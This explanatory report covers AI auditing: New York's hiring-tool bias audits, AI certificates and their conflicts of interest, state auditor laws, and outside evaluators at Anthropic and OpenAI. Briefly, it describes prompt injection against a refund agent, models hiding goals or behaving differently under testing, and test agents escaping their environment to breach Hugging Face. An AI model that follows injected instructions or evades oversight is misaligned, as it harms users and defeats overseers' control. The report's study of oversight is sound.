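Even the published audits were hard to find. Employers put them in page footers, in FAQs or among other legal notices, and the emails turned up two that the students had missed. None of the audits included enough explanation of its figures to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Some employers had posted their vendor's report, so the 18 audits included only 13 different reports.

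The compliance rate is unknown because nobody outside the 391 employers knows how many of them used a tool that the law covers. The rate was about 5% if all of them did, 6% if 300 did, and 90% if only 20 did.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and do not have to publish their reasons. An employer with no posted audit may not use such software, or may legitimately fall outside the law because it gives the score less weight than some other criterion, like the second employer in the CV example. It may also have an unfavourable audit that it has decided not to post, which would be a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer in the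 study posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the search took place when the law was new, but later counts were not much higher. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

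Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest a common repository for audits. Together, these changes would make a missing audit much stronger evidence that an employer had broken the law.

### Unpublished results, missing data and vendors

The published audits were favourable. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, only nine were below 0.8. But according to Wright and colleagues, people in the audit industry whom Groves and colleagues interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post the audit.

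Auditors have some commercial interest in describing the problem as widespread, but their account fits employers' incentives well. An audit with a low ratio gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence for a federal discrimination claim, which could cost far more than the city's fines. An employer with a bad result may therefore hide it and risk the fines. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions and may simply have stopped using the tool.

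Auditors also struggle to get the data they need. PYMNTS reports in *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* that many employers do not record applicants' race and sex. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list data requirements and data reliability among the main difficulties they had in automating the audits.

The number of unknowns matters because missing answers can change the result. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.8. In an extreme case, 20 of the women left the question about sex blank and all 20 failed. The auditor would then see 40 of 80 women passing and calculate a ratio of 1.0.

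DCWP does not let auditors infer applicants' missing race or sex data, with software or otherwise, which is a reasonable precaution against wrong guesses. But when an employer lacks enough data for a statistically significant audit, DCWP lets the auditor use test data and requires only an explanation of where they came from. An employer that never asks applicants about race or sex can therefore end up with an audit that uses no data from real applicants, and so lacks the main advantage of a New York audit over the invited ones.

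Vendors are the other obstacle because they usually train and maintain the models. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to a model's workings or training data. The city can regulate employers within its borders, but not software companies based elsewhere, and DCWP states that vendors are not responsible for having their tools audited. An employer can therefore be fined for lacking an audit that its vendor is unwilling to help with. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) advises employers to require vendors by contract to support audits. Large employers can probably insist on this more easily than small ones.

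### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcement agency

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the review found the enforcement "ineffective".

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the Comptroller's method. Both work for DCI, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at DCWP and two other city bodies, read DCWP's procedures, and made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line. They also re-examined DCWP's own review of 32 companies that had published audits.

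DCWP relied on complaints to find violations. In September 2024, the agency told Columbia News Service that it had received none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024), and the city had not brought any enforcement actions by then. Complaints may not have been getting through. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer suspected of breaking the law. Applicants also rarely know enough to complain. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who writes about hiring software, told Columbia News Service that rejected applicants are "none the wiser", since they hear nothing about why they failed.

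The review of the 32 companies is more worrying. DCWP had found one problem among them, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations. But every company in the group had already published an audit, so these were probably among the more conscientious employers. The figure doesn't cover employers that had published no audit.

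According to DLA Piper, DCWP also did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law.

Accounts differ on how much DCWP could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. Even on the narrower reading, DCWP could have read published audits properly without special powers.

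In its response, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, train staff, track each complaint, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

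The agency's lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because it had done little to look for any. Better complaint handling will help applicants who already suspect a violation. It will do much less about employers that wrongly decide the law doesn't cover them, because applicants are unlikely to know how much weight an employer gives a score.

### Enforcement and new laws in 2026

DCWP has become more aggressive overall since the Comptroller's report. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But much of the agency's recent work has been on issues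 like hidden fees, personalised pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

There was less sign of a change for hiring tools. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt were still warning employers not to take "quiet enforcement activity" to mean they were safe, and they described the same audit, publication and notice duties that had applied since 2023. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (Local Law 25 of 2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees.

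It is hard to say whether the audits have reduced discrimination. Some employers have stopped using the tools in New York, including one that told Wright and colleagues it still uses them elsewhere. Their New York applicants now depend on human reviewers, whose decisions don't have to be audited under Local Law 144. An applicant may read that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85, for example, but still can't tell whether human reviewers would do better or worse.

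Illinois and Connecticut do not require bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions, and has prohibited uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. That prohibition goes further than New York's Local Law 144, which does not itself penalise a bad audit result. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, mainly requires notices to applicants and employees. It also allows courts to consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test their tools, though they won't have to publish the results.

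## Certificates for AI products and the firms that issue them

New York employers have to publish the figures from their bias audits. Most other buyers of AI get much less information from the vendor, often just a badge on its website. The badge stands for a certificate, an assessor's statement that a product or organisation met a named standard at a given time. A buyer therefore needs to know what the standard covers. The three standards that AI vendors now advertise cover quite different things.

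ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, SOC 2 covers security and related controls, and AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which are systems that not only produce text but also take actions such as looking up records or sending emails. Some companies hold all three. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to auditors, had ISO 42001 certification and a SOC 2 report before it added AIUC-1, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

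### What each certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines a vendor's "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to control its AI. If the vendor sells a shop an AI agent that answers customers' emails and issues refunds, the auditor might ask whether the vendor has assessed the risk of wrong refunds, put somebody in charge of that risk and acted on complaints.

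The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. An accredited certification body first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then checks whether the organisation runs it effectively. The certificate lasts three years, with annual upkeep. An auditor can complete all of this without testing the agent. The audit is still useful, because a vendor is unlikely to notice wrong refunds if nobody is responsible for them.

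SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* calls it an "assertion-based examination". The vendor describes its system and asserts that its controls meet the AICPA's criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines the assertion. The examination always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For the refund agent, the accountants might check whether a sample of people who had left the vendor had lost access to customers' emails.

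A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months. The vendor gets an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, although many vendors advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The criteria include little about AI so far, but KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, expects upcoming changes to cover it.

AIUC-1 is the newest of the three. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 requirements in six areas. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against it, describes how an assessment works. After an initial check, AIUC helps the vendor fix any gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then tests the agent for problems such as invented answers, data leaks and unsafe use of its tools. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and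 decides whether the vendor conforms to the standard. Most organisations need about four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

One of the tests is for "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A tester could email the shop's agent a complaint containing a hidden instruction to refund a stranger's order.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
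|---|---|---|---|
| **What the assessor examines** | How the organisation manages AI | Security controls, plus up to four related areas | The chosen AI agents and the controls around them |
| **Who does the work** | An accredited certification body | An independent accounting firm | AIUC runs the tests, and an auditor accredited by AIUC reviews the evidence |
| **How often** | Every three years, with annual upkeep | Usually every year | Tests at least quarterly, controls every year |
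| **Does anyone test the product's behaviour?** | No | Not for risks specific to AI agents | Yes |

Of the three, only AIUC-1 is designed to catch an agent that gives refunds to non-customers who ask for them. But none of the three requires anyone to check whether the shop's customers got the refunds they were owed.

### The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

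The two examinations complement each other. AIUC might find that the refund agent ignores malicious emails, but that result means little when any of the vendor's engineers can rewrite the agent's instructions the next day. Accountants doing a SOC 2 examination can check who can make such changes and who approves them, but they would not normally find out how the agent responds to a malicious email.

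AIUC's quarterly retesting is a clear improvement on an annual audit because agents change quickly, but a vendor that updates its agent every week will still make about a dozen changes between tests. Buyers also may not see the retest results. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

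AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against it. Two certificates issued a year apart may therefore be based on somewhat different requirements.

"Business risk" is narrower than harm, since it normally means the chance that a company loses money, data or its reputation. If a shop's AI agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the shop gains from her loss. AIUC-1 has sections on safety and effects on society, but Zeltser notes that a vendor can sometimes meet requirements in these judgement-based areas with documents alone.

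### Commercial interests and insurance

The AICPA's interest is fairly clear, since it governs SOC 2 and represents the accountants who sell SOC 2 examinations. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart that presents the growth of AI as a source of new work for accountants. Deloitte, EY and PwC, among the largest firms, were already preparing AI assurance services by June 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025), which compared the opportunity to the earlier boom in checking companies' environmental and social claims.

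Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC raised $15 million from investors in 2025 to build a business in insurance, audits and certification. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

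AIUC also helps vendors fix their products before it tests them, which is close to Desai's own example of a conflicted evaluator. Schellman, Desai's firm, says it acts only as an independent assessor and gives clients no advice. Schellman's review of evidence is therefore separate from the consulting, but AIUC does both the consulting and the technical testing.

AIUC's founders argue that insurance keeps them honest, because they would bear losses on agents they certified. In February 2026 AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses caused by invented answers, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). It is the "world's first" only under a narrow definition, because the Financial Times had reported eight months earlier that some insurers were covering losses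 from malfunctioning chatbots.

The founders' argument is sound but limited. Suppose an insurer collects $1 million in premiums from certified vendors and expects to pay $600,000 in claims. If lenient testing doubles the claims, the insurer loses $200,000. An ordinary auditor that approved the same vendors would keep its fees and might lose nothing unless somebody sued.

It is harder to say how strongly this applies to AIUC. Traditional insurers back its policies, so some of the losses probably fall on them, while AIUC gains from every vendor that wants a certificate. Insurers also lose money only when somebody makes a valid claim, and a caller who never discovers that a voice agent gave them a wrong answer will not make one.

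AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them choose their own auditors. Insurers would then risk their own capital on each assessment. That seems a better safeguard than a voluntary policy for particular losses, though insurers would still pay nothing for harms that no one discovers.

### One certified product

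On 27 August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that its AI platform aIQ Capture had received AIUC-1 certification, a first for a Big Four firm. KPMG describes the product as an "organizational intelligence platform" that uses AI agents. It had gone through more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection and attempts to make it invent facts or produce harmful content.

A company considering aIQ Capture can learn from this that someone outside KPMG tried to make the product misbehave and was satisfied with the results, and that KPMG has controls around it and was willing to have them examined. Many AI products have no such evidence behind them. Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that a vendor's controls have been tested.

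KPMG's announcement gives the number of tests but not the number of failures, how serious they were, or whether KPMG fixed them. Even a perfect score would leave doubt, because an agent that failed one request in 300 would have about a 5% chance of passing 900 randomly chosen tests in a row. If it handled 3,000 requests a day, it would fail about ten times a day. AIUC's tests are also deliberately hostile rather than a random sample of ordinary use, which makes them better at finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how often a normal user will get a wrong answer.

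The announcement also doesn't identify the version of the product, the AI model inside it, or the tools and data it could access during the tests. These details matter because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", and Zeltser notes that the vendor decides which agent to certify and in what setting. If a client connected aIQ Capture to its own personnel files, for example, the certificate would not show that anyone had tested the product with such files. The certificate doesn't cover KPMG's other AI products either.

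KPMG also has ISO 42001 certification, which gives a buyer some reason to think the firm manages its AI systematically. Neither certificate contains evidence of how aIQ Capture has affected the clients who use it or the people those clients make decisions about. To find out, a buyer would have to ask existing clients or run its own trial.

KPMG is also joining the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape the standard. In the same announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". KPMG could eventually sell audits against a standard that it helps shape and that its own product has passed. Such overlaps are common in a young market with few qualified people, but buyers should know about them.

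Similarly, Fieldguide's announcement quotes Desai, whose firm sells audits against AIUC-1, calling the company's tests "some of the most rigorous technical testing we've seen". An auditor that praises certified companies in their publicity will find it awkward to criticise them later.

### The allegations against Delve

The worst failure for a certificate is that nobody did the checks. An anonymous whistleblower accused the startup Delve of this in March 2026. Delve sold software that automated much of the work of getting a SOC 2 report and showing compliance with privacy laws. It was backed by the startup investor Y Combinator and valued at $300 million, according to Inc.

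deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company had misled hundreds of customers into believing that they complied with the rules. Inc. summarises the main accusations as identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and the use of unaccredited overseas firms. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that Delve allegedly sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without properly checking them. Delve publicly disputed the claims and said that the reports resembled one another because they used standard industry templates.

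The allegations remain unproven, and templates, Delve's explanation, could plausibly account for some of the similarities. Two vendors with the same password policy could reasonably describe it in the same words. But templates would be a poor explanation if reports on different companies contained the same test results, since an auditor is supposed to get those from each company separately.

While the dispute was still going on, Delve clients Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc. By August, KPMG was listing Lovable, which makes AI software for building apps, among the companies with AIUC-1 certification.

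The accusations concern security and privacy compliance, so they bear on half of the AICPA's joint offering but are not evidence against AIUC-1 or ISO 42001. In a SOC 2 examination, the accountants are supposed to test the vendor's evidence and reach their own opinion. If a software company both prepares the evidence and brings in the accountants, the accountants may come to depend on that company for work and have less reason to question the evidence. Buyers would have trouble noticing, because a careless report can look the same as a careful one.

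IANS warns that legal liability could rest with the companies that relied on a bad report, and Inc. notes that these companies may have unknowingly shown false credentials to their own customers.

The AICPA checks this work mainly through peer review, in which accountants from one firm examine another firm's audits. According to CertPro, the AICPA advises reviewers to look at several SOC 2 engagements when a firm produces many, and to examine how the firm uses templates and automation. This should make mass-produced reports easier to catch, since identical results stand out only when somebody compares the reports. AIUC-1 is probably harder to fake with paperwork because AIUC tests the agents itself, but the rest of the assessment still depends on documents and an auditor the vendor chose.

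### Accreditation

Accreditation is a formal judgement that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to do a certain kind of work. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits certification bodies for ISO 42001. It granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024, and Schellman says it was the first firm to receive one. SOC 2 examiners are accountants, who need a state licence to practise.

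AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Besides Schellman, it has provisionally accredited Sensiba. The British standards body BSI also audits vendors' controls for AIUC-1, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Zeltser observes that AIUC-1's status as a "standard" therefore rests on AIUC's own authority. A buyer who doubts an AIUC-1 auditor has to complain to AIUC, whereas one who doubts an ISO 42001 auditor can complain to ANAB, which did not write the standard and does not sell the certificates.

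Each of the three schemes restricts who may issue its certificate or report, but none restricts who may use the title "AI auditor". An unaccredited consultant can generally use the title and sell a report based on whatever criteria they like. The White House accord of September 2026 also did not specify who would qualify as an assessor.

### California's registry and standards

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that begin to address this. The first, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Earlier drafts would have started the scheme in 2027.

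A covered audit assesses controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with California law. The law's text is narrower than a ban on all AI audits by unregistered people, which is how the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes it. A vendor could apparently still buy an ISO 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate from an unregistered auditor if the work did not assess controls needed under state law. An unregistered consultant could also keep the title of AI auditor.

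AB 1405 contains the most detailed independence rules so far in this field:

- An auditor may not assess a system or control that it materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- It may not take the job if it has a financial or other interest likely to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such an interest.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a job with real responsibility for the subject of the audit.
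- The people doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on it.

The first rule would create difficulties for AIUC if, as part of a covered audit, it tested controls that it had helped a vendor build. The last rule is weaker than in earlier drafts, which would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited. Under the final version, an auditor could start discussing a job with a client within days of finishing a favourable report on it.

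Each report must state its scope, results and limits, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. Such a statement would have helped readers of HireVue's press release, which blurred the narrow scope of ORCAA's work. But auditors have to give the report only to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules, and their reports count as meeting the law's requirements if they address the same subjects. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against accountants in good standing, and the Government Operations Agency, which runs the registry, handles complaints against everyone else. The exemption avoids duplicate rules for a profession that already has them. It also gives accountants an advantage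 over specialist AI auditors, who may understand the technology better but have no licensing board.

To register, auditors must list their accreditations and methods and explain the basis for any claims about accuracy, but the law does not require an exam or a minimum qualification. It does require the members of an audit team to have the necessary knowledge between them. The state can remove auditors who break the rules, after giving them a chance to respond. The registry must state that registration is not an endorsement, but some buyers will probably read a state registration number as a sign of quality, since auditors must display it in their advertising for covered audits.

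The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Its representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill premature because the field lacked objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber's members include companies that might have to pay for audits, but Bennett had a point, because a registry can identify auditors without showing whether their audits are any good.

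The second law, SB 813, is meant to supply standards. It takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Under the framework, "independent verification organizations" will assess AI systems. They must show expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards.

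The legislature changed the bill considerably before passing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the June 2026 version would have created a seven-member state commission to write minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. Trade associations for technology companies opposed that version. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

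The final framework in SB 813 is voluntary, so California companies that expect a poor result can decline to take part, much as HireVue and pymetrics could have declined to invite auditors. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual outside audits of frontier developers.

### Virginia's study of licensing

A 2026 Virginia law, HB 797, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how to regulate AI auditors and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition, which advocates third-party audits. The aim is to license independent verification organizations through an existing or new state agency.

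A licensing scheme could go further than California's registry by requiring auditors to prove their competence before they start work. It would also be harder to set up. The state would have to decide what an AI auditor needs to know, and someone qualified to check a hiring tool for bias may not know how to test a medical device. Strict requirements could leave only a few large firms able to do the work. The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

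## Outside evaluators at the largest AI developers

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, agreed to let outside researchers work with them over longer periods, examine non-public information, and publish their conclusions. People in the field call these researchers "embedded evaluators". This arrangement is more demanding than certification, where buyers who rely on a certificate seldom learn what the assessor saw.

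Unlike auditors of hiring tools, embedded evaluators are mainly concerned that developers could lose control of their most capable models, for example if a model pursued a goal that nobody intended and hid this from the people overseeing it. Much of the evidence about that risk is in the developer's experiments and logs, and in what its staff know. Access to the developer is therefore more useful here than access to the vendor would be in the case of the refused bank loan, where the vendor never learned what happened to the applicant.

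### From pre-release tests to embedded teams

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three problems with this. First, some of the worst failures could happen long before release, while the developer is using the model internally. For example, a model with the wrong goals might try to tamper with its successor's training. Second, the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

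A security breach in 2026 illustrates the first problem. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator and would benefit if developers accepted this argument, but it seems right about this incident.

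The outside investigation of the breach consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

The investigators came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Earlier in the year, METR had tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. The access included the models' raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

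In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require some redactions.

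Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. These evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what happens inside AI models, as evaluators. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

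The terms of outside evaluation have changed quickly, even for METR alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked under an older arrangement that allowed Anthropic to block publication entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

| | What the evaluators could examine | Control over publication |
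|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI** | Seven agreed questions, without querying the main model | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| **METR's misalignment review at Anthropic** | Only the company's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| **METR's embedded team at Anthropic** | Internal tools and information, much as an employee could | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
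| **OpenAI's four embedded evaluators** | Whatever falls within each evaluator's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

To be of much use, an outside evaluator needs both substantial findings and a broad right to publish them. METR's misalignment reviewers had read only one document, so Anthropic perhaps had little reason to redact their work. The embedded team sees far more information that competitors would want.

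METR does not take money from AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This free use is a real benefit to METR, but it is a much weaker tie than the fees companies pay for a certificate.

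Anthropic holds that an evaluator should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement more easily than the operational one, because its embedded staff work in Anthropic's offices and on Anthropic's equipment. This arrangement is hard to avoid if they are to see what employees see.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In its first big assessment with high access, METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to find and fix problems in each one. If AI does most of the research, progress might also keep accelerating as the models improve.

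Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. This was roughly 140 working days of staff time, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and computing power.

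METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, on which success is easy to measure. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

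The estimate depends heavily on METR's method, and other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On a simple reading, if progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI contributed about 0.8 of the extra unit and other causes, such as more computing power, contributed 0.2.

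Outsiders could not easily have reached the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but that pattern no longer fits once unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz also notes that some METR staff had expected much less acceleration, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. It is therefore unlikely that the evaluators simply found what they expected.

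### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, in which it argues that its models are safe enough to use and release. METR reviewed the part on automated research in the August 2026 report, and could compare the public version with a longer private one.

Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

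The public statement was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3, which would have very different implications for how soon stronger safeguards are needed. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the problem. An evaluator with complete access to the model but not to company documents would have missed it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR disagrees about the "early warning threshold", a level of progress that Anthropic had set for itself in advance, and thinks it plausible that the company had already crossed it by then.

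Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The company's public position moved towards METR's, though it is unclear how much METR's work influenced the decision.

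In an earlier disagreement of the same kind, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating research. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR has thus published criticism of a company it depends on for access at least twice in 2026.

### What Anthropic removed

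The public cannot check much of METR's reasoning on acceleration. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic let METR share the highest-level conclusions freely, and said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

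METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Even so, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

METR reported no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is probably the most worrying of its findings, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This omission is especially important because sceptical readers can't check the finding and can only decide whether to trust METR, whereas they can use public numbers to dispute what it says about the benchmark index.

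METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Different experts might well draw different conclusions from such evidence, so outsiders lose more by relying on METR's summary than they would if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction.

### Loyalty, secrecy and a shortage of evaluators

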